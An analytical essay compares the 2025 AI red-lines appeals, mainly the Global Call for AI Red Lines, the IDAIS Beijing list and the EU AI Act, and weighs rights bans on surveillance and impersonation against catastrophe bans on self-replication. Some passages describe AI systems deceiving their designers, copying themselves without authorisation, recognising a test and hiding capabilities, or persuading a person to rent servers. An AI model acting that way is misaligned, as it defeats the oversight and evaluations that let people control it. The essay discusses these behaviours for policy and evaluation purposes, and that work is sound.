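# Surveillance, impersonation and pandemic risks in the 2025 AI red-lines and superintelligence appeals

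## Separate lists of forbidden AI before September 2025

An AI red line is a ban on an AI use or behaviour that the ban's proponents consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Two public appeals drew wide attention to the idea in the autumn of 2025. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched that September, suggested possible bans on mass surveillance, AI systems that pass as human, weapons of mass destruction and systems that copy themselves. In October, the Statement on Superintelligence mentioned lost civil liberties and possible human extinction in the same sentence.

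Each appeal contains a mixed harm list, which names both rights harms (injuries to privacy, liberty, equality or dignity) and catastrophic harms (mass death or an irreversible loss of human control). Before September 2025, two groups had mostly drawn up their lists of forbidden AI separately, with different evidence and culprits in mind.

Rights advocates, the people and organisations whose main work is defending human, civil or digital rights, base their objections on what police forces, border agencies and employers already do. Mass surveillance means monitoring whole crowds or populations instead of particular suspects, for example with cameras in a public square that check every passing face against a database. Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or character and treating those who rate badly worse. An example would be a housing office turning away a tenant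 because of a score based on the tenant's social media posts.

People focused on catastrophic harms, many of them computer scientists, worry about events that have not happened yet and might leave no chance to recover. An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that somebody has deliberately built or altered. They fear that an AI model might help a small group with little training make, say, a more contagious influenza. Self-replication means an AI system copying itself without human authorisation, for example by copying its files to a rented server that its operators don't know about. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

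In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

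### What rights advocates wanted banned

The rights list with the widest agreement dates from November 2021, when the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It includes the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The sentence has no exceptions, but it is not legally binding. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that states apply the text voluntarily and that the 193 members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. The sentence appears under proportionality, which covers whether an AI method suits a legitimate aim and respects human rights, rather than in the separate paragraph on safety and security.

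The European Union, by contrast, accepted exceptions in exchange for binding rules. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, binds companies and public authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the prohibited practices as the EU's "red lines". They include harmful manipulation and deception, social scoring, individual risk assessment (predicting who will commit a crime), untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (sorting people by data about their bodies), and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement.

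Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans particular techniques, with exceptions written into the bans, and does not use the words "mass surveillance". Social scoring is illegal only where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the conduct. Employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* confirms. The ban on inferring race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data does not cover categorising such data in law enforcement. Police may use live facial recognition in public where it is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as searching for an abduction victim.

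The same regulation mentions self-replicating models and chemical and biological risks in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Legislators imposed duties to assess and reduce those risks, and reserved outright bans for rights harms and related abuses.

That pattern has held since. A 2026 amendment, summarised in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, added two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that create or manipulate intimate material without the consent of the person shown, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans in through the wrong procedure, and that companies can still export systems that the EU forbids at home. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains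 in its guide *Prohibited practices* that most of the bans rest on the EU's power over its internal market. A system sold only abroad never enters that market, which probably helps explain the export gap.

Rights advocates had meanwhile taken up the phrase "red lines" for their own campaigns. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, published a report on when campaigners should ask for an AI red line, by which it means a ban, most clearly one in legislation. The report deals mainly with police use of facial recognition, where the evidence is richest, and collects three arguments:

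- The technology may endanger rights, such as privacy and freedom of assembly, in ways that no safeguard can repair.
- It may widen the gap in power between institutions and individuals, who in some countries learn of a deployment only from the newspapers.
- It may not work well, with racial and gender biases that lead to wrongful arrests.

Inaccuracy is probably the easiest of these to explain to a legislator, but it is risky to rely on because engineers reduce error rates, and a campaign based on errors then loses its case. ARTICLE 19 therefore warns against relying on it alone, and quotes the view that face surveillance "is dangerous when it works and when it doesn't". Rights advocates and people worried about catastrophe both hold that a better-performing system can be more dangerous, so they are closer on this point than their separate lists suggest.

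San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first American city ban on official use of facial recognition in 2019, and Berkeley, Cambridge and Boston followed. ARTICLE 19 found that these bans varied. Some stop a city from buying the technology but leave open whether it may accept it as a gift or use results that somebody else has produced. Various cities exempted criminal investigations, missing persons cases or information that officials received by accident, and some later reversed their bans. In Europe, members of the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to prohibit several biometric systems for public mass surveillance, but negotiators then weakened the prohibitions. Very few of these measures meet the strict definition of a red line. ARTICLE 19 therefore advises campaigners to combine the demand for a ban with court cases, temporary moratoriums and pressure on companies, any of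 which may lead to legislation later.

The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, was drafting the first binding international convention on AI and human rights. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers*, dated 11 April 2024, opens its demands with the heading "Draw clear red lines on AI that is incompatible with human rights". This was seventeen months before the Global Call and more than two years before rights groups took their own red lines to the United Nations in July 2026.

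Amnesty International asked for explicit bans on public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. It also wanted companies and governments to stop producing, selling and exporting remote biometric technologies that lead to mass surveillance. In a footnote, it cited the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist whom New York police identified and located using facial recognition. The draft treaty, by contrast, left each state to assess whether it needed a ban or a moratorium, and the Council of Europe kept that arrangement in the convention it adopted in May 2024.

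In its submission, Amnesty International also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and on all systems that use sensors to profile and target humans. Its concern with these systems was who decides to use force, and against whom. It did not ask for bans related to engineered pandemics or machines that escape their makers.

### The Beijing list

A month before Amnesty wrote to the Council of Europe, a group of scientists applied the same phrase to quite different dangers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent researchers from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew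 Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories call a non-exhaustive list:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
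- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
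- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

Set beside the rights lists, this one hardly touches them.

| Text | Social scoring | Surveillance | Weapons | Self-replication | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Rejected outright | Mass surveillance rejected outright | No specific ban | No ban | Voluntary |
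| EU AI Act, Article 5, 2024 | Banned under conditions | Some biometric techniques banned, with exceptions | No ban | No ban | Binding law |
| Amnesty International, April 2024 | Ban demanded | Ban on public facial recognition demanded | Ban on certain autonomous weapons demanded | No demand | Advice to treaty makers |
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Absent | Absent | No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | No copying without human approval | Scientists' proposal |

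The lists differ in which actors they restrict as well as in subject matter. All five Beijing lines restrict what an AI system may do or be able to do, whereas the rights lists restrict people and institutions, such as a police force that scans a crowd or an agency that scores its clients. The organisers of the Global Call later made this a distinction between uses, meaning what people may do with an AI system, and behaviours, meaning what the system itself may do.

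Limits on how AI models behave need different enforcement from limits on how people use them. Campaigners can find out, if sometimes late, that a city has bought face recognition software, and they can sue. They cannot find out in the same way whether a model would copy itself if it had the chance. The Beijing signatories therefore asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to make access to global markets depend on common safety standards. Developers would have to show, by tests or even mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. They took Cold War scientific and diplomatic cooperation as their precedent, while rights advocates look to human rights law.

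The omission of surveillance at the Beijing meeting can be explained without diplomacy. The scientists had come to talk about catastrophe, and China had joined in adopting UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance in 2021. Surveillance would still have been an awkward topic. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from the hosts' side, reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials received it with enthusiasm.

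Later dialogues covered the same kinds of risk. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a 2024 meeting in Venice, the signatories want developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. The 2026 London Declaration, described in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. One human rights advocate, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice statement, as Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* reported, but the list of catastrophic risks still included no rights harms.

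### Two texts that already mixed the harms

The earlier of the two mixed texts, the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, came from the rights side. The Public Voice, a coalition founded by the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, released it in October 2018 in Brussels, where the world's data protection commissioners were meeting. Most of its twelve provisions concern fair treatment. For example, people should be able to learn the basis of a decision about them and to have a human make the final one. One provision prohibits secret profiling, and another prohibits national governments from keeping a general-purpose score of their citizens or residents. The last provision requires an institution to shut down its AI system if humans can no longer control it.

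The twelve provisions combined a ban on social scoring with a rule requiring shutdown when control is lost, three years before UNESCO acted. However, none of them mentions pandemics or self-replication, and the shutdown rule could apply to a faulty benefits system as easily as to a superintelligence.

The Rome appeal of 12 September 2025, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, contains much more of both. It came out of the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which Saint Peter's Basilica and three partner bodies organised at the Vatican. LeggeZero, an Italian newsletter whose author helped write the appeal, describes the discussion in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the Nigerian digital rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma met in person, while Hinton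 followed online. They went through the document line by line, sometimes heatedly, and debated what "superintelligence" meant.

The result is a list of "principles and red lines" addressed to Pope Leo XIV, global leaders and all people of good will. Under it, governments and corporations should not weaponise AI for coercion, social scoring or "unwarranted mass surveillance". AI systems must never make life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts. Nobody should be free to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public has clearly and broadly consented. The Statement on Superintelligence set almost the same two conditions that October. The list calls for enforcement through a binding international treaty and an independent institution with real powers.

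The drafters worded some prohibitions more strongly than others. Building uncontrollable systems "must be legally prohibited", while unwarranted mass surveillance only "should not" happen. UNESCO's 2021 sentence had no such qualifier. A government that runs a large surveillance programme will nearly always say it has a warrant of some kind, so the word "unwarranted" weakens the prohibition considerably. According to LeggeZero, the group "pared down adjectives", but it kept this one.

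The people who agreed on the text also stressed different parts of it. Tegmark, in Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025), complained that a new pasta dish has to pass more checks before release than a superintelligence. Birhane, in Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), called the declaration an important move towards a future of dignity and rights, which she said also requires confronting the use of AI by governments and large technology companies "to power genocide and enable mass surveillance".

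## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: its text, its examples and their revision

On 22 September 2025, ten days after the Rome appeal, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, used a speech at the United Nations in New York to announce the Global Call for AI Red Lines. She spoke at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. In a press statement that day, she warned of "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violations".

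Three organisations ran the campaign with 20 partners: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that works on major AI risks; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), they reported more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, and gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree.

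The idea for the call came from people worried about catastrophe. Su Cizem, an analyst at The Future Society who was then working with CeSIA, describes how it began in a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*. The team left the Paris AI summit of February 2025 disappointed at how little attention safety had received. They circulated a statement asking the next summit to return to the subject, collected signatures from some very senior people, and then wondered whether they could ask for something bigger. After a couple of months of discussion, they chose red lines, which had been among the most popular requests in a large consultation that The Future Society ran for the Paris summit.

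### What the signatories signed

The Global Call for AI Red Lines consists of four short paragraphs, fewer than 200 words in total. In the first, the signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen several dangers: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of individuals including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". In the second, they warn that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. In the third, they ask that red lines build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. In the last, they call on governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

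Only the last phrase in the list of dangers refers to rights violations. It could cover a national network of face-recognition cameras, a biased benefits algorithm or a court that sentences people by software, and it does not specify who might commit the violations. The signed text does not contain the words "surveillance", "social scoring", "impersonation" or "self-replication".

The Call does not contain the word "extinction" either. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and a lead organiser, wrote that the team hesitated for a long time before leaving the word out because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. They considered the loss of "meaningful human control" a good substitute because it comes before most of the worst scenarios and policymakers find it more concrete.

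Surveillance, impersonation and self-replication appear on the campaign's website in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) below the text, one of which is about concrete examples of possible red lines. At the launch the organisers gave eight examples, which they also published in *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. They wrote that the examples show the kind of boundary that can win broad international consensus, but that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats would have to settle the definitions. According to a note above the FAQ, the answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

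Much of the press coverage did not make this distinction. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* opened by reporting that the signatories wanted limits on AI, "for instance, not allowing AI to impersonate a human being or self-replicate". AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* more carefully attributed the idea of bans on mass surveillance, social scoring and "impersonating people" to those behind the campaign. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO explained that the campaign does not prescribe a definitive list.

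On a plain reading, a signatory has agreed only to the call's four paragraphs. A former minister who supports his country's camera network could sign without contradiction, provided he does not regard it as a systematic rights violation. Nor does the text promise that anyone will seek a ban on such networks, even if a human rights lawyer signs for that reason. Some signatories have read more into it. IEEE's *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines* announces a talk by Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, that presents the initiative as a way to amplify prohibitions already emerging, including those on mass surveillance and social scoring.

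When a critic on LessWrong complained that the central question was what the lines are, Segerie replied that a specific red line in the statement would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". He said that even the core team could not agree on wording, and he thought some of the drafts would have done more harm than good. But in the same exchange he wrote that the FAQ "makes it pretty clear what people are signing on for". These claims are hard to reconcile. If signatures cover the FAQ, the organisers changed what people had signed when they later rewrote it. The organisers' own disclaimers suggest that signatures don't cover it, in which case they can't be counted as support for a ban on mass surveillance.

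Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the Call for its vagueness. That is a little unfair, because Segerie's account of the drafting suggests that the alternative was no text at all. But the signed text is vaguer about rights harms than about other dangers. It names pandemics, manipulation and a loss of control, which a reader can roughly picture, while rights harms stay abstract until further down the page.

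The FAQ also describes a weaker outcome for the end of 2026 than the signed text does. The signatories want an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. In the FAQ, the organisers suggest that by that date either the UN General Assembly might take up a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might issue a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. Either could happen without any government restricting surveillance cameras or AI training.

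### The examples, by use and by behaviour

By July 2026 the Global Call for AI Red Lines website had ten examples. The organisers sort their examples into uses of AI by people and behaviours of the AI system itself.

| Example | Type | In the FAQ since | What the ban would cover | Precedent the entry cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Launch | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Agreement between the US and China |
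| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Launch | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Launch | Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI | UNESCO's 193 member states |
| Human impersonation | Use | Launch | AI systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human | None |
| Children's safety | Use | By July 2026 | Child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | None |
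| Large-scale persuasion | Use | By July 2026 | Better-than-expert persuasion that manipulates large populations | None |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Launch | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Launch | AI systems that help people develop such weapons | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Launch | AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Consensus of Chinese and American scientists |
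| Termination principle | Behaviour | Launch | AI systems that nobody can shut down at once after losing control | Universal Guidelines for AI |

Half of the entries cite precedents, which vary widely in authority. The weapons conventions are binding treaties with nearly worldwide membership, although they long predate today's AI chatbots. The nuclear example rests on a 2024 understanding between two heads of state. UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance is voluntary, and the scientists' consensus, the Beijing list of March 2024, binds no government. The termination example goes further than its source, the Universal Guidelines, which oblige an institution to shut down a system it can no longer control. The FAQ version would forbid anyone to develop a system that resists immediate shutdown.

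All the rights harms on the list are uses of AI, as they were on the older rights lists, while the AI behaviours come from the other tradition. Half a year before the launch, the World Economic Forum (2025) listed unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction as examples of behavioural red lines.

Whether a red line bans a use or a behaviour determines who has to prove what. The organisers explain this in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, OECD.AI, whose views the OECD does not necessarily share. A ban on a use limits the people who deploy or operate a system, even though the system may well be technically able to do the forbidden thing. A ban on a behaviour applies to the system's design, and the developer must show before release that the system will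 never cross the line, even if a user orders it to.

The categories of uses and behaviours overlap in practice. Several entries under behaviours are restrictions on releasing or deploying something. The July 2026 version of the cyber entry also includes mass social engineering attacks (tricking people into giving up passwords, for example) that novices could carry out with AI help, which is a use in the ordinary sense of the word.

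The OECD.AI article treats surveillance as both a use and a behaviour. It includes a ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces. It also says an AI agent must be unable to track the neighbours' movements or monitor the street, even for a user who only wants better home security. This restriction on behaviour would usefully stop a general-purpose assistant from spying, but it would do little about the software that police forces buy, because that software is meant to track faces.

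### Two meanings of impersonation

The word "impersonation" has one meaning in the FAQ and another in the OECD.AI article. The FAQ example concerns disclosure and bars AI systems from deceiving users into believing that they are talking to a human. A system can violate this rule without pretending to be a particular person, and it complies if it says at the outset that it is an AI.

The OECD.AI article treats mimicry as a forbidden use of AI. Under it, nobody may direct a system to produce a voice, video or text that passes for a particular person's, even if the system can do so, because the result can be fraud, manipulation or damage to that person's reputation. The article treats posing as human as a forbidden behaviour, and says systems must be designed never to claim to be a real person or to have a physical presence.

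Three cases show how far the meanings diverge:

- A customer service bot calls itself Anna, chats about its weekend and never mentions that it is software. It breaches the FAQ example, but it mimics nobody.
- A satirist publishes a fake video of a prime minister under a large label reading "made with AI". It mimics a real person, but nobody who reads the label is deceived about what made it.
- A criminal clones a young woman's voice and has an AI system telephone her grandmother to ask for money. This breaches both.

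The victims differ too. Undisclosed AI wrongs the person in the conversation, who has lost the chance to decide how far to trust it, while mimicry may wrong somebody who never took part and does not know that the imitation exists. The first would therefore need a labelling duty, and the second something like a right to one's own voice and face. A diplomat who reads AFP's phrase "impersonating people" cannot tell which of these the campaign means, and the website and the article together suggest that the organisers had not quite decided.

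### Mass surveillance as a worked case

The surveillance example in the FAQ prohibits "the use of AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance". If governments accepted this wording, it would bind whoever operates the systems. That mainly means states, because they have the cameras, the telephone records and the police. It might also mean companies that track people's movements for advertising, although the organisers do not mention them.

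Neither the FAQ nor the OECD.AI article defines mass surveillance clearly enough to settle what counts as a breach, though the article refers to public spaces. Suppose a city puts face-recognition cameras in its main railway station and compares every passing face with a list of 500 wanted people. The software would examine tens of thousands of travellers a day, which is mass surveillance on the usual definition, but the police would answer that they are looking for 500 people and delete the data on everyone else. EU law would allow this kind of live recognition for certain listed purposes, so a red line that holds "under any circumstances" would require the EU to tighten its AI Act. A ban limited to public spaces would also not cover an agency that feeds a whole country's emails to a language model.

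Verification is harder still. The organisers propose enforcement through a treaty, national regulators who license systems and punish violations, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators are a sensible choice when the likely offender is a company, but when it is the interior ministry, the treaty would rely on a government to police itself. International inspectors could examine an AI model, but they would learn little from it about which cameras a ministry has connected to it or whose faces are on the list. For that they would need access to police databases and security agencies, which few states would grant. So far, surveillance programmes have come to light mostly through journalism, litigation, procurement records and leaks.

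A ban on surveillance could be more precise. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a London workshop in December 2025 discussed banning the use of AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression, including by repurposing public surveillance infrastructure. Whether someone had broken this ban would depend on why they targeted a person, which a court can investigate. The drawback is that the surveillance at the railway station would probably be lawful, as long as the police targeted only ordinary suspects.

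### Self-replication as a worked case

The self-replication example would bind developers and deployers, a much smaller group whose offices an inspector can visit. The organisers consider it among the easier lines to define, because copying "involves identifiable actions and outcomes". They contrast it with power-seeking, another of the Beijing lines, where it is hard to tell whether an AI system is grabbing resources or just performing its task well.

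The FAQ version forbids AI systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation, so a developer would be in breach as soon as a model acquired the ability, even if the model never used it. One commenter under the LessWrong post objected that this could outlaw harmless software, such as evolutionary algorithms, in which small programs copy themselves inside a larger one. Others replied that such copies are contained, unlike a program that spreads to other people's machines. Another commenter linked to a 2024 paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Segerie accepted that the paper showed replication was possible in principle, but thought that the models of the time could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. By a strict test of capability, some developers may already have been in breach before the campaign began.

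What counts as authorisation is also unclear. An engineer who makes a backup has clearly authorised it, but a user who tells an AI agent to copy itself onto ten rented servers may not have. The Beijing scientists asked for both human approval and human assistance, while the FAQ requires only authorisation. A system that copies itself without help on a user's instruction would fail the Beijing test but might pass the FAQ's.

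"Significantly improving themselves" is the vaguest part. Companies already use AI models to write code and run experiments that go into the next model, so participants in the London workshop noted that any threshold would look arbitrary. Segerie accepts an arbitrary threshold. He argues that regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft pick a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and that the important thing is to have a number. He cites a possible threshold from OpenAI's own framework, under which a model reaches the critical level if, among other things, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. He offers no comparable measure for mass surveillance.

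A regulator could test directly whether a model will copy itself. Testers would put the model in a sealed environment with its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the login for a second machine, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and check the logs to see what it does. Copying would be a clear result, but a failure to copy would be weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the test. According to The Future Society, participants in London worried about this, and suggested monitoring models' written reasoning and having computing providers log large workloads. They also pointed out that a model cut off from servers might persuade a person to rent one.

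The organisers put the burden of proof on developers, as happens with nuclear power stations. Asked whether the developers of current language models can show that their systems will not cross a given line, they answer "probably they cannot". Those developers would have to redesign their systems. Taken literally, a strict behavioural red line would thus remove today's leading models from the market, and governments that want those models for economic or military reasons are unlikely to agree to it soon. The kind of inspectorate the campaign proposes still suits self-replication far better than surveillance, because the remaining problems with self-replication are largely technical and the regulator would not be investigating itself.

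### The revision of July 2026

Between the launch and July 2026, the organisers revised the list of examples but left the signed text unchanged. They kept all eight original examples, including mass surveillance and impersonation, added two uses and expanded the cyber entry.

The new children's safety example would ban using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to facilitate hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. It would also require child-facing systems to undergo a child-rights impact assessment before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. These requirements are sensible, but they are conditions for allowing a product, and a red line is supposed to be an unconditional prohibition. The persuasion example covers AI systems that demonstrably persuade better than human experts and that somebody uses to manipulate large populations at once, for instance in an election.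 Both conditions have to hold, so a company could release a superhuman persuader as long as nobody misused it in this way.

The cyber entry grew from a single sentence to include three minimum cases: the social engineering attacks, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and AI systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

Much of the new wording resembles the London workshop's, and the organisers seem to have carried the workshop's proposals over into the FAQ. Participants there had called for child-rights impact assessments, a ban on systems that facilitate "hidden or manipulative interactions", and monitoring after release on the grounds that these harms are cumulative. They had also wanted to bar AI systems with "superhuman persuasion" from deployment, which was stricter than the new wording because it would have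 barred a system for having the ability.

The revision left out the proposals from the same workshop's discussion of human rights. These included the ban on political surveillance, a rule that no AI system may decide criminal sanctions, a right to contest AI-influenced decisions, and limits on gathering the population's data in one place. The surveillance entry in the FAQ is still the single line it was at launch, although the campaign's own workshop had produced better language. The revision did add protection for children, which is a matter of rights as well as safety, so the campaign did not turn away from rights altogether.

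### Six workshops, six domains

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops, starting in New York in October 2025 and continuing in London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris, which hosted two. Officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part, along with researchers from leading AI companies. Speakers at the Delhi session on 18 February 2026 included Denmark's technology ambassador, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, an adviser from Brazil's foreign ministry and Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI (AI Safety Connect, 2026).

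According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" across every workshop: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the FAQ examples fit at least loosely into one of these domains, but mass surveillance fits none of them, and undisclosed impersonation is not listed as a separate domain.

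The London report does not quite match this account. The Future Society, which convened 76 experts from 16 countries for the session, found seven domains. One combined manipulation with children's safety. The list also included autonomous control of critical infrastructure and "human rights & justice", whose first item was "political surveillance overreach". The organisers' claim about the six may still be true in a narrow sense, because all six came up in London, but it leaves out critical infrastructure and human rights. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), a short summary of the same event, omits human rights from its list of risks, though this proves little because it omits loss of control too.

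It is also somewhat doubtful that the participants arrived at these categories "independently". The same organisations convened the meetings and picked many of the participants, and they describe the London session as directly informed by the campaign. If people invited to discuss the Global Call choose categories close to its own, that is only weak evidence that the rest of the world would too.

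Neither the FAQ nor the London report explains why surveillance dropped out. Cizem comes closest to an explanation in the Into AI Safety interview. Describing the Delhi workshop, she distinguishes risks that are more or less contained within a country, depending on how that country thinks about "certain human rights", from the inherently cross-border risks that international coordination is for, such as some biological, cyber and loss-of-control scenarios. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* likewise introduces the six as "inherently transnational".

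This explanation fits pandemics, but it fits the rest of the list less well. A chatbot that encourages a child to keep secrets from her parents is no more transnational than a surveillance camera in a railway station. The chatbot's maker may be in another country, but the camera's maker often is too, which is why Amnesty International wanted to stop exports of biometric surveillance technology.

Surveillance is hard to verify, as the worked case shows, which is another possible reason it is not among the six. But manipulation is among them, and the London participants found it at least as hard to verify. They disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation, and doubted that anyone could prove that a particular AI system had caused a particular psychological harm.

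The choice of participants may have had some effect on which risks were listed. Cizem recalls that the organisers in London asked people which risks they found most unacceptable given their area of expertise, so a group with more biosecurity specialists would name more biosecurity risks. But somebody in London did raise surveillance, at enough length to fill a section of the report. It disappeared later, when the organisers condensed six workshops into one list. Impersonation overlaps with manipulation, so whoever drew up the list may have thought it was already covered.

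Judging by the organisers' other writing, the most plausible reason they left out surveillance is that they were looking for points on which rival governments would agree. In their FAQ, they call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and The Future Society says that its work is to identify where international consensus is within reach. The participants in London told them that geopolitics particularly limits red lines based on human rights, in a world that includes non-democratic states. The UN Security Council's debate on AI in the week of the launch also supports this explanation. The encouraging passages that Segerie quotes from the Secretary-General, China and France are about weapons and human control.

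The campaign's own precedent counts against this. If all 193 members of UNESCO have rejected mass surveillance, it ought to be among the easiest red lines to agree on. The members could probably adopt the sentence because it was voluntary, and many would probably resist the same words in a treaty with inspectors. The organisers can't easily say so in the FAQ, where they present the UNESCO text as evidence of consensus. Many governments don't want to build a pandemic virus or an uncontrollable AI system, so they would lose little if these were banned. But many of them run surveillance programmes, which a ban on mass surveillance would restrict.

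### The limits in Anthropic's contract

In the July 2026 FAQ, the organisers argue that international red lines are possible, citing a company that refused its own government. Early that year Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their employers to uphold the same limits.

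This use-type red line concerns a rights harm, and somebody defended it at the risk of losing money, so it is better evidence than most of the voluntary texts the campaign cites. It also shows that such lines are weak when only a supplier backs them, because a customer who dislikes a restriction can look for another vendor. That is presumably why the letter from Google and OpenAI staff mattered. The wording was also narrower than UNESCO's. A limit on mass *domestic* surveillance protects people in the United States but leaves the department free, under that clause, to watch everyone else, although human rights law does not make privacy depend on where a person lives.

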